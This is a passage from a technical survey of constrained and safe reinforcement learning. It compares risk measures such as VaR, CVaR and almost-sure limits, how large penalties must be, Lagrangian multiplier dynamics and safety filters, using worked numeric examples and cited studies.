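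On the first task, the difference in return between the two constraints is small compared with the spread. On the second it is large, but the learning algorithms also differed, so the choice of constraint may explain only part of it. Unsafe episodes were common in all these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about events as rare as one in a thousand.

Probability constraints are also harder to train with. Whether an episode counts as safe depends on every step in it, which makes the training signal noisy in long episodes. Chen and Paternain propose a compromise in which each step counts as safe only if the preceding *N* steps were also safe. Setting *N* to 0 gives the cumulative constraint, and setting it to the episode length gives the probability constraint. They prove that every choice of *N* guarantees (1 − δ)-safety with a suitable threshold. They also report that intermediate values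 of *N* balance return and safety better than either extreme in simulated driving and navigation tasks.

### Value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) turns a probability constraint around. It fixes the probability and gives the smallest cost level that the policy exceeds no more often than that:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\inf\{\eta:\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>\eta)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is the same as requiring the cost to exceed ℓ with probability at most ε. For VaR at 95 per cent, ε = 0.05.

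In the example, VaR at 95 per cent is 0 for all three actions, because even the aggressive policy avoids the event in 99.9 per cent of episodes. A limit on VaR at this level therefore cannot exclude any of them, so the best return stays at 10 and the limit gives no protection against the event. VaR would still be 0 if the event were a thousand times worse.

An event affects VaR only if its probability exceeds ε. At 99.95 per cent (ε = 0.0005), the aggressive policy's VaR is 5,000 and the cautious policy's is still 0. Under any limit below 5,000, the decision-maker can act aggressively at most four times in nine and cautiously otherwise, which limits the return to 8.89. The decision-maker therefore needs to know roughly how probable the event is before choosing the VaR level.

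### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which banks call expected shortfall, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes. CVaR at 95 per cent averages over the worst 5 per cent, so α = 0.05. Some researchers name the measure by the size of the tail instead and would write this as CVaR₀.₀₅. The constraint and the definition are

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du\;\le\;\ell$$

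where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at position *u* when one lines up all episodes from the cheapest (*u* = 0) to the most expensive (*u* = 1).

When costs take only a few values, the common shorthand for CVaR, "the average cost when the cost exceeds VaR", can give the wrong answer. In the example VaR is 0, and the average cost above 0 is 5,000 for both the aggressive and the cautious policy, even though the event is ten times as likely under the aggressive one. The integral gives a CVaR at 95 per cent of 100 for the aggressive policy, 10 for the cautious one and 0 for deferring.

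Any policy that keeps CVaR below a limit also keeps VaR below it at the same level, as Tangri and Calliess explain, but many policies meet the VaR limit and fail the CVaR one. They propose a stricter constraint still, which uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost and holds whatever the shape of the distribution:

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell$$

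In the three-action example, the lowest ℓ that satisfies this constraint at 95 per cent is about 694 for the aggressive policy and 218 for the cautious one. A designer who kept a limit of 100 but switched from CVaR to this constraint would therefore rule out always acting cautiously. Tangri and Calliess accept the extra caution to get an estimate that stays stable when violations are rare, unlike estimates of CVaR from few samples.

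### When a CVaR limit is a limit on the average

The three CVaR values in the example are the expected costs of 5, 0.5 and 0, each divided by 0.05. In a million episodes of the aggressive policy, about 1,000 contain the event, for a total cost of 5 million. The worst 5 per cent is 50,000 episodes, which include all 1,000 with the event and 49,000 with zero cost. Their average cost is 100.

In general, suppose the event has probability *p*, it is the only source of cost, and *p* is no larger than α. Then all the cost falls within the worst fraction α, and

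$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{pH}{\alpha}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

A limit of 10 on CVaR at 95 per cent, a limit of 0.5 on expected cost and a limit of 0.0001 on the event probability then accept the same policies and lead to the same best return of 8. Replacing a limit on average cost with an equivalent CVaR limit therefore adds no protection against a lone rare event.

For costs that are never negative, CVaR can't exceed the expected cost divided by α, an inequality that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses. Limiting expected cost to αℓ therefore keeps CVaR at or below ℓ. But it may rule out policies that meet the CVaR limit, because the mean also includes cost outside the tail.

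Small routine costs can cause the two constraints to favor different treatments. Suppose the monitoring that comes with the cautious treatment causes each patient discomfort that adds 6 to the cost, and the aggressive treatment has no such cost. The cautious treatment's expected cost rises from 0.5 to 6.5, above the aggressive treatment's 5. Its CVaR rises from 10 to 16, still far below the aggressive treatment's 100. A budget of 5 on expected cost would now allow the aggressive treatment, which kills ten times as many patients, and rule out the cautious one. A CVaR limit of 20 would do the opposite.

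Routine costs can also make up much of the tail. Suppose instead that, under either treatment, one patient in ten has a side effect with a cost of 50. VaR at 95 per cent is then 50 for both treatments and is still unaffected by the deaths. CVaR becomes about 149 for the aggressive treatment and 60 for the cautious one, so their ratio falls from ten to about two and a half. If the constraint is meant to prevent deaths, a separate limit on deaths is clearer than a limit on a single measure of all harm.

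Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail in experiments where cost accumulates over many steps. They tested policies from five standard safe-learning algorithms on three robot navigation tasks, each with a budget of 25 for the mean cost per episode. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean was within budget for only one combination of algorithm and task, where it was 19 and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

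CVaR is closer to the mean divided by 0.1 when the worst tenth of episodes accounts for more of the total cost. In their figures, that share is about 73 per cent for the combination with a mean of 19. It is 89 per cent for another, with a mean of 51 and a CVaR of 455, so the rescaling gives a fair estimate there. For a third, with a mean of 48 and a CVaR of 116, the share is only about a quarter, and a limit on either the mean or CVaR is a poor substitute for a limit on the other.

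Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on a navigation task with many hazards, including limits on the tail itself. As they tightened each one, the return fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two tasks where a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, several methods brought the tail cost within budget and kept most of the return. They suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ in whether a policy can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. Because these results come from learned policies, the lost return includes both the reward given up to meet the constraint and the shortfall from algorithms not finding the best policy that meets it.

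### A tail narrower than the event

A designer could try to focus CVaR on disasters by averaging over fewer episodes. The table compares CVaR at the 95 and 99.95 per cent levels, again assuming that the event is the only source of cost.

| Measure | Aggressive | Cautious | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.95% | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
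| CVaR at 99.95% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

At 99.95 per cent, the tail is the worst 0.05 per cent of episodes. The aggressive policy causes the event in 0.1 per cent of episodes, so every episode in its tail contains the event and CVaR equals the full 5,000. CVaR would still be 5,000 if the policy caused the event twice as often. Once the event's probability exceeds the tail's width, CVaR reflects how bad the event is but not how often it happens.

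The best return then jumps from 8.89 to 10 when the limit reaches 5,000. A limit just below 5,000 keeps the event probability just below 0.0005, while a limit of exactly 5,000 excludes no policy. The best return is concave in a limit on the mean but not in a limit on CVaR, because CVaR isn't an average over all episodes. A coin toss between the aggressive policy (CVaR of 5,000) and deferring (CVaR of 0) produces the event with probability 0.0005. That is just enough to fill the tail, so the mixture has a CVaR of 5,000 rather than the average of the two, 2,500.

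At 95 per cent neither problem arises, because no available policy causes the event in more than 5 per cent of episodes. For CVaR to reflect both the frequency and the size of a rare event, a designer should therefore keep the tail wider than the highest event probability among the policies considered.

### The period that a limit covers

A limit of "no more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster" needs a stated period. The aggressive policy meets the limit if it applies to each episode separately, since the policy's chance of disaster per episode is one-fiftieth of the limit. But if the limit applies to 1,000 episodes together, even the cautious policy fails, because its chance of at least one disaster is 9.5 per cent.

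If episodes are independent and the event has probability *p* in each, the chance of at least one event in *n* episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the largest *p* that keeps this chance at or below 5 per cent, and the best return when the decision-maker uses the same rule in every episode.

| Episodes covered | Largest event probability per episode | Best average return per episode |
|---|---|---|
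| 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.00051 | 8.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.000051 | 5.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000051 | 3.26 |

1,000 episodes is half a year of patients for the clinic and four years of trading for the desk. At the clinic, the limit means treating about half of the patients cautiously and deferring for the rest. If a committee applies the same 5 per cent limit to four years of trading instead of one day, it cuts the best return from 10 to 5.56, possibly without intending to.

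Real episodes may not be independent, since market losses tend to come together and a bad batch of a drug can harm several patients. Even then, the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate chances, a bound that Wachi and colleagues use to relate constraints to one another. Limiting the probability to 0.00005 per episode therefore keeps the chance of any event over 1,000 episodes at or below 5 per cent. In the example, using this bound lowers the return only from 5.56 to 5.5.

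A limit on the chance of at least one event also has a loophole. Once an event has happened, further events can't make the violation worse, so a policy that remembers the past can take the aggressive action from then on. A clinic that followed such a policy would give every patient after the first death the full dose. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a policy that has already overspent its budget. A limit on the expected number of events avoids this, because each further event adds to the total.

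### Limits that apply at every moment

A limit on the total over a long period lets the decision-maker take risks where they earn most. Suppose half of the clinic's patients gain 12 from the full dose and half gain only 8, the same as from the reduced dose. The average for the full dose is still 10. With a budget of 0.5 expected deaths per 1,000 patients, the clinic can give the full dose to 444 of the patients who gain more from it and the reduced dose to everyone else. The average return is about 9.8.

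If the clinic must instead keep each patient's own risk below 0.0005, it can't give anyone the full dose unless it chooses who gets it by lottery. Without a lottery, everyone gets the reduced dose and the return is 8. That is about 1.8 less than when 444 patients get the full dose, but the loss may be justified because those patients would bear most of the risk.

Wachi and colleagues describe two versions of a limit that applies at every step *h*:

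$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_h]\le\xi_h\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{P}_\pi(c_h\le\xi_h)=1$$

Here $c_h$ is the cost at that step and $\xi_h$ is its limit, which can change over time as a speed limit does along a road. The first version limits the average across episodes, so an individual episode may still exceed the limit, whereas under the second every episode must stay within it.

A limit on cost at each step doesn't stop small costs from building up. For a resource such as fuel, the running total matters. McMahan and Zhu study *anytime constraints*, which require the running total to stay within a budget *B* throughout the episode, in every possible outcome:

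$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{t}c_h\le B\ \text{ for every } t\Big)=1$$

When costs are never negative, a limit on the running total is no stricter than a limit on the final total. It becomes stricter when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. A car that starts with 50 litres, uses 60 and takes on 30 meets a 50-litre limit on the final total, but it runs out of fuel on the way if it needs more than 50 litres to reach the filling station.

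### Almost-sure limits

An *almost-sure constraint* requires the total cost to stay within a limit with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C\le\Delta)=1$$

For any Δ below 5,000, this constraint is equivalent to the earlier budget of zero. Only the policy of always deferring satisfies it, and that policy has a return of 3. Randomising does not help, since taking the cautious action even one time in a million leaves some chance of the event. Making the cautious action a thousand times safer would not change the answer either. If every action carries some risk, as is usual in medicine, no policy satisfies the constraint.

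Limiting the cost of every run, rather than the average cost, lowers expected reward when each high-reward option exceeds the limit by itself. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) give a small example with three routes in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. Two of the routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. If no journey may cost more than 4, the traveller must take the third route and earns 3. If only the average cost must stay at or below 4, the traveller can take a costlier route half the time and the third route the other half, earning 5.5 on average.

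In other problems, the strict limit does not reduce the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can go left or right. Each move left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and a move right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, earning 5 units of reward and causing 5 units of damage every time.

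If only the expected damage must stay within 5, an agent with no memory should go left with probability 5/6 at each step. This also earns 5 on average, but the outcomes vary widely. One episode in six ends immediately with no reward, a third of episodes cause more than 5 units of damage, and about one in fifty causes more than 20. The policy that counts to five avoids this variation, but it has the same expected reward and expected damage, so a constraint on expected damage alone gives no reason to prefer it.

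### Remembering the cost already spent

The policy that goes left five times must base its choices on how much damage it has already done. Castellano and colleagues show that without this information, the only safe policy is to go right immediately, for a return of 0. An agent that chooses by its current position alone faces the same situation after every move left, so if it has any chance of going left once, it has some chance of going left six times.

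In an example from McMahan and Zhu, an agent takes two steps. The first uses up the whole budget or none of it, with equal probability. On the second, the agent can earn a reward *x* at a cost equal to the whole budget. If the total cost may never exceed the budget, an agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward only when the budget is intact, and earns *x*/2 on average. An agent that doesn't remember can never take the reward, and earns nothing. If only the expected cost is limited, an agent without memory can take the reward half the time and also earn *x*/2 on average, but its total cost is twice the budget in a quarter of episodes.

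Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on total cost is equivalent to requiring each step to cost no more than what is left of the budget. With one constraint, a policy therefore needs to remember only one extra number, the remaining budget. This could be tracked through a patient's cumulative dose of a toxic drug or a fund's losses so far this year. A designer who leaves it out of the state may see a large fall in return and blame the constraint instead of the missing information.

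An agent that tracks its remaining budget never needs to randomise under an anytime constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove that for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and never accumulates more cost than the randomised policy could. A clinic using such a policy would not have to justify random choices to its patients.

However, the best return can be very sensitive to the budget. If the only rewarding action costs exactly *B*, any lower budget reduces the return to zero. Anyone setting such a limit should check the return at slightly higher and lower budgets first.

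Strict limits also make the best policy harder to compute. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The task includes the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. Their exact method took about a minute to solve a problem with 15 steps. A faster method, which let the agent exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent, solved a problem with 100 steps in two seconds. A designer can stay within the original budget by giving the faster method a correspondingly smaller budget and accepting whatever return that allows.

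McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to limits that must hold on average, with a given probability or with certainty, whether they apply to the final total or at every moment. Linear programming already handles limits on averages when policies may randomise. For the others, McMahan proves that allowing small violations of the constraint makes a near-optimal policy computable in polynomial time, provided the problem has finitely many states and only a few constraints.

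### Matching the constraint to the harm

| What the constraint limits | Where it fits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | Harms that add up across many episodes, where one large harm is as bad as many small ones with the same total | Reading it as a promise about each episode, or putting minor costs and disasters in one budget |
| Probability of the event | A single, clearly defined event that is about equally bad each time | Leaving out the period that the probability covers |
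| VaR | Losses that happen more often than the chosen tail probability, such as ordinary trading losses | Choosing a level at which the rare event doesn't register, such as 95% for an event with probability 0.001 |
| CVaR | Losses that vary in size, where the worst ones matter most | Expecting more protection than from a limit on the average when one rare event is the only cost, or making the tail narrower than the event |
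| Cost at every moment | Speed, fuel, cumulative dose and other quantities that must stay within bounds throughout | Giving the policy no record of the cost already spent |
| Any occurrence (almost-sure) | Harms that at least one acceptable course of action avoids entirely | Applying it where every action carries some risk, so that no policy qualifies |

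## Enforcing the constraint with penalties, multipliers or safety filters

A constraint determines which policies are acceptable, but the designer still needs a method for finding a good one among them. The total drop in return is the reward loss plus the shortfall of the policy that the method delivers:

$$J^*-J(\hat\pi)=\big(J^*-J^*_{\text{safe}}\big)+\big(J^*_{\text{safe}}-J(\hat\pi)\big)$$

Here $J^*$ is the best return without the constraint, $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the best return with it, and $J(\hat\pi)$ is the return of the policy the method produces. No method can avoid the reward loss, but a better method could remove the shortfall.

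With a budget of 0.0002 in the three-action example, the best safe policy earns 8.22, so the reward loss is 1.78. If a method produces a policy that always defers, that policy earns 3, a further shortfall of 5.22. The method then accounts for about three quarters of the total drop of 7, but someone who saw only the total would blame the constraint. A method can also fail by producing the aggressive policy, which earns 10 and so has a negative shortfall, but exceeds the budget fivefold. It therefore makes sense to check a policy's cost before its return.

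### How large a penalty must be

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty *M* from the reward each time the event occurs. The designer picks *M*, which need not equal the true harm *H*, but the thresholds are the same as for *H*. A penalty below 2,222 makes the aggressive policy best, one between 2,222 and 50,000 makes the cautious policy best, and a larger one makes deferring best. For a budget of 0.0001, any penalty in the middle range gives the best safe policy, and that range spans a factor of more than twenty, so the designer doesn't need to set *M* precisely.

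To get the general threshold, compare a risky action that earns $r_1$ and causes the event with probability $p_1$ with a safer one that earns $r_2$ and causes it with probability $p_2$. The safer action has the higher penalised reward when

$$r_2-p_2M>r_1-p_1M,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M>\frac{r_1-r_2}{p_1-p_2}$$

If the safer action carries no risk, the penalty must exceed the riskier action's extra reward divided by the probability of the event. For the same extra reward, an event ten times rarer needs a penalty ten times larger, so the required penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

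Large penalties on rare events also make the average reward hard to estimate, because nearly all episodes have no penalty and a very few have an enormous one. The table compares the cautious action with deferring, where the reward gain is 5, and supposes that the cautious action's event probability could be lower than in the example. The last column gives the number of cautious episodes needed to estimate the average penalised reward with a standard error of 1, using the penalty in the middle column.

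| Event probability of the cautious action | Penalty needed to make deferring better | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.00001 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 0.000001 | 5 million | 25 million |

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that works whatever the task's rewards are, because a larger one slows learning. By a safe policy they mean one that makes the probability of the event as small as possible, which in the example is always deferring. Their formula for the reward that the agent should receive on reaching an unsafe state is

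$$\bar R=\min\Big\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards. *D* is the longest average time any policy takes to finish an episode. *C*, the controllability, is the smallest difference that changing the policy makes to the chance of finishing safely. In the three-action example, *D* is 1, *C* is 0.0001 and the rewards run from 3 to 10, so the formula gives −70,000. The penalty is larger than 50,000 because it has to work even if the cautious action earned 10.

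An agent can rarely measure *D* or *C*, so the algorithm that Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose uses the spread of the agent's own value estimates as the penalty. This amounts to assuming that *C* is 1. The penalty then grows as accidents lower the estimates. They tested the algorithm where accidents are common, such as in a grid world where a random move replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. In the three-action example, the penalty would start near 10 and could approach 50,000 only after many of the events it is meant to prevent.

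### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* proves that some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe, and that any larger penalty does no harm. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, constructs a case in which every finite penalty can fail. Both results are correct, but they depend on different assumptions about chance.

*Safe Value Functions* studies deterministic systems. It defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. A robot that has just driven off a shelf is outside the kernel even before it hits the floor. The proof assumes that every system outside the kernel fails within a fixed time.

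*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same idea in a form that needs only a short calculation. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within *T* steps, and that after failing the agent receives −*K* at every step. At best, it collects the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for *T* steps before the penalties start. A safe action guarantees at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action is better whenever

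$$r_{\max}\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}-K\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}<\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^T}-r_{\max}$$

No event probability appears in this condition, because failure is certain after an unsafe action. However, the factor 1/γᵀ grows exponentially with the delay T between the mistake and the failure. For a delay of 100 steps, it is 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and about 37,600 at γ = 0.9. *Safe Value Functions* finds the same exponential dependence and suggests penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. In a clinic, this would mean penalising the toxic dose rather than the death that follows weeks later.

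The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. *Safe Value Functions* computes this penalty for a simulated satellite that should settle at a target position. With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was 1 for being near the target at any speed, the satellite could earn reward on its way to a crash, and the penalty had to be about 111.

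Besanson's example has two actions. The safe one earns 0. The risky one earns *G* with probability 1 − ε and otherwise breaks a rule, for which the agent loses *M*. The risky action has the higher expected reward when

$$(1-\varepsilon)G-\varepsilon M>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{G}{G+M}$$

However large *M* is, the risky action is best when the violation probability ε is small enough. With *G* = 10 and *M* at a million, this happens when ε is below about one in 100,000. Repeating the choice until a violation ends the process doesn't change which action is best, because it only multiplies the risky action's expected reward by a positive factor.

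The two results don't conflict, because they differ in what the designer knows when choosing the penalty. In Besanson's case, the designer has to fix *M* before knowing ε. If ε is known, any *M* above *G*(1 − ε)/ε is sufficient. *Safe Value Functions* assumes that an unsafe action always ends in failure, so ε is effectively 1 and the threshold stays moderate unless the failure comes late. The formula of Nangue Tasse and colleagues applies to cases between these two. It allows randomness and gives a finite penalty for each fixed environment, but that penalty grows without limit as *C* approaches zero.

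Besanson's case is more relevant to rare events. A designer who can show that every risky action causes the event with probability at least 0.0001 can calculate a sufficient penalty. Without such a lower limit, no penalty is certain to be large enough. Suppose the clinic sets *M* at 100,000 to forbid the cautious treatment, and a new formulation of the drug then cuts the treatment's event probability to 0.00002. The penalty needed to forbid it rises to 250,000, so the cautious treatment becomes best again. That outcome is right if a death counts for 100,000, but not if the clinic meant to ban the risk altogether.

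The claim that larger penalties do no harm also holds only when the budget is zero. With a budget of 0.0001, raising the penalty from 40,000 to 60,000 lowers the return from 8 to 3. *Safe Value Functions* restricts its theorem to the zero-risk problem and says that if randomness makes some risk of failure unavoidable, penalties will probably make the policy worse and a limit on risk is more suitable.

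### How a Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty

A designer who has a budget in mind but doesn't know the right penalty can let the training process look for it. A Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one function,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where *d* is the budget and the multiplier λ acts as the penalty. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and its cost.
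2. Change the policy so as to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
3. Replace λ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta(J_c(\pi)-d)\}$, where η is a step size.

The multiplier λ therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a learned price of violating the constraint. Adding the method to a standard algorithm such as PPO takes only small changes. The algorithm replaces an action's estimated advantage in reward with that advantage minus λ times the action's estimated effect on cost.

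The table shows how the method runs on the three-action example, with a budget of 0.0002 and η set to one million. For simplicity, the method here uses each policy's exact event probability and switches immediately to the best policy for the current λ.

| Update | λ | Best policy at this λ | Event probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Aggressive | 0.001 | +800 |
| 2 | 800 | Aggressive | 0.001 | +800 |
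| 3 | 1,600 | Aggressive | 0.001 | +800 |
| 4 | 2,400 | Cautious | 0.0001 | −100 |
| 5 | 2,300 | Cautious | 0.0001 | −100 |
| 6 | 2,200 | Aggressive | 0.001 | +800 |
| 7 | 3,000 | Cautious | 0.0001 | −100 |

From 3,000, λ falls by 100 at each update until it reaches 2,200, when the cycle restarts. Each cycle produces one aggressive policy and eight cautious ones. Averaged over the cycle, the return is 8.22 and the event probability is 0.0002, the same as for the best safe policy. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either an aggressive one, whose event probability is five times the budget, or a cautious one, which earns 0.22 less than the best safe policy. Keeping all nine policies and drawing one at random for each episode would match the best safe policy on both measures.

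In real training, λ can move in the wrong direction because the method has to estimate the event probability from a batch of episodes. In a batch of 1,000, the aggressive policy has a 37 per cent chance of producing no event, in which case λ falls even though the policy is far over budget. The cautious policy has a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one event, which makes the estimate at least 0.001 and raises λ by 800 or more even though the policy is within budget.

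Delay causes a different problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy violates the constraint for as long as λ lags behind. If instead the policy is slow to respond, λ overshoots, and when the event is rare, the overshoot takes a long time to correct. Here λ can rise by 800 per update but can't fall by more than η*d*, or 200, because cost can't go below zero. If the policy took 70 updates to respond, λ would reach 56,000, where deferring is best. λ would then take about 500 updates to return to 2,222, and the agent would defer for about the first 30.

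Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to the objective. For a fixed policy with cost *c*, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(*d* − *c*), where *d* is the cost budget. This expression is linear in λ, so the exact solution is zero if the policy is under budget and the largest permitted value if it is over, however small the excess. Updating λ in small steps softens this jump, but λ and the policy still react to each other and can oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

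Several remedies come from control engineering. PID methods, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits to Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, adjust λ using the current excess cost and its trend as well as the accumulated excess. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop with unknown disturbances. It shows that the classic and PID updates have the form of special cases of its controller, and it reports less oscillation. Yu and colleagues add a term that makes the best λ change gradually. They also give extra weight to costs in episodes with high penalised returns, so that λ can start to rise before the average cost exceeds the budget. These methods should help when costs are frequent, but none can respond to an event that has not yet appeared in the data.

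### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why fixing λ and solving an ordinary problem with a single reward doesn't work in general, even if the designer knows the correct value of λ.

With a budget of 0.0002, the correct multiplier is 2,222 (more exactly, 20,000/9). At that value, the penalised returns are

$$10-0.001\lambda=7.78\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8-0.0001\lambda=7.78$$

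for the aggressive and the cautious policy. Every mixture of the two also scores 7.78. The best safe policy, which acts aggressively one time in nine, is among them, but nothing in the penalised return singles it out. An optimiser could just as well return the aggressive policy. A slightly lower multiplier would make the aggressive policy the unique best, and a slightly higher one the cautious policy, so no fixed penalty reliably produces the mixture that earns 8.22.

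The blog post's general argument is that fixing λ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, for which some optimal policy makes no random choices. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, that policy can't solve it. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, every strategy wins equally often, but the opponent could adapt to exploit any strategy other than picking at random. Similarly, the policy has to be one for which λ would not change if the method were allowed to update it. In the example, such a policy uses exactly the whole budget.

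In a similar example from *Safe Value Functions*, the best safe policy takes a risky action one time in ten. At the correct penalty of 10, all policies score the same, however often they take that action.

This problem doesn't arise when the best safe policy doesn't need to randomise. With a budget of 0.0001, that policy is always cautious, and any multiplier strictly between 2,222 and 50,000 makes it the only optimal policy. Even with the budget of 0.0002, a designer who settles for the cautious policy loses just 0.22. The dangerous mistake is to accept the aggressive policy because its penalised score ties for the highest.

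If λ keeps changing during training, the method can find the mixture, but the speeds at which λ and the policy change relative to each other matter. The post recommends changing λ quickly and the policy slowly. In a simulation with two actions, the policy settled on the correct mixture when its steps shrank in proportion to 1/*k* and those of λ in proportion to 1/√*k*, where *k* counts the updates. When the speeds were swapped, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. The three-action example cycles for the same reason, since its policy adapts completely at every update. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two learning speeds for constrained problems update the policy faster than λ. Even with the recommended order, the simulated policy oscillated and converged slowly, which the post describes as worrying for such a simple problem.

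### What a perfect safety filter guarantees

Penalties and multipliers change the agent's objective, whereas a safety filter leaves the reward alone and replaces unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter need not make the agent perform worse than the best safe policy.

Their constraint requires that the agent almost surely never enters a set of failure states. They define the maximal safe set Ω* as the largest set of non-failure states in which some policy can keep the agent forever, whatever the random outcomes. It is the stochastic counterpart of the viability kernel. In a state *s* of Ω*, the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those for which every possible next state is also in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

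The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts inside Ω*, and that the rewards are bounded. The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must also stay the same over time. It then has three parts:

1. The agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place, provided that its usual conditions still hold, such as enough exploration.
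3. A policy whose return is within some small amount of the best in the filtered environment is, when the agent runs it through the same filter, within that amount of the best safe policy.

The third part follows from a comparison of two maximisations. An agent with the filter chooses among all actions but experiences only their filtered versions. The filter turns the full set of actions into exactly the set of safe ones, so for any estimate *V* of future value,

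$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

where *s*′ is the next state after the action that the agent actually carries out. The filtered problem and the safe problem therefore have the same equation for the best value, and the equation has only one solution.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". In the terms used here, a perfect filter reduces the shortfall to zero as training continues, but it does not reduce the reward loss. In the three-action example, it leaves only deferring, so the agent earns 3, compared with 10 without the constraint. If deferring also carried some risk, Ω* would be empty and the theorem would not apply.

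Oh and colleagues tested filters in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated car and two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They built two approximate filters around a learned fallback policy:

- The value-based filter used a learned estimate of whether the car was still safe.
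- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and let the car proceed only if the simulation brought it to a stop without a collision.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no safety violations in any of five training runs per task. Each run lasted 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task, for a total of 1.25 million steps. With the value-based filter, the car had some violations, but fewer than with either of two methods without a filter. These were SAC, an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm, with each episode ending at the first violation, and CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained problems.

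The filtered agents' final returns matched or exceeded those of both comparison methods. On the goal task, CPO earned much less in the same number of steps but caught up with more training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned the most, even when CPO trained to convergence.

This is good evidence that a filter can make training safe without hindering the agent, but the experiments do not measure the reward lost to the constraint. SAC was itself partly constrained, because a violation ended the episode and cut off all later reward. Staying safe also sacrificed little reward in both tasks, since the circle lay inside the walls and the shortest path to the goal often missed the obstacles. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Learning the fallback took another 2 million simulated steps, and the rollout-based filter cannot run without a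 simulator.

### Filters for a budget above zero

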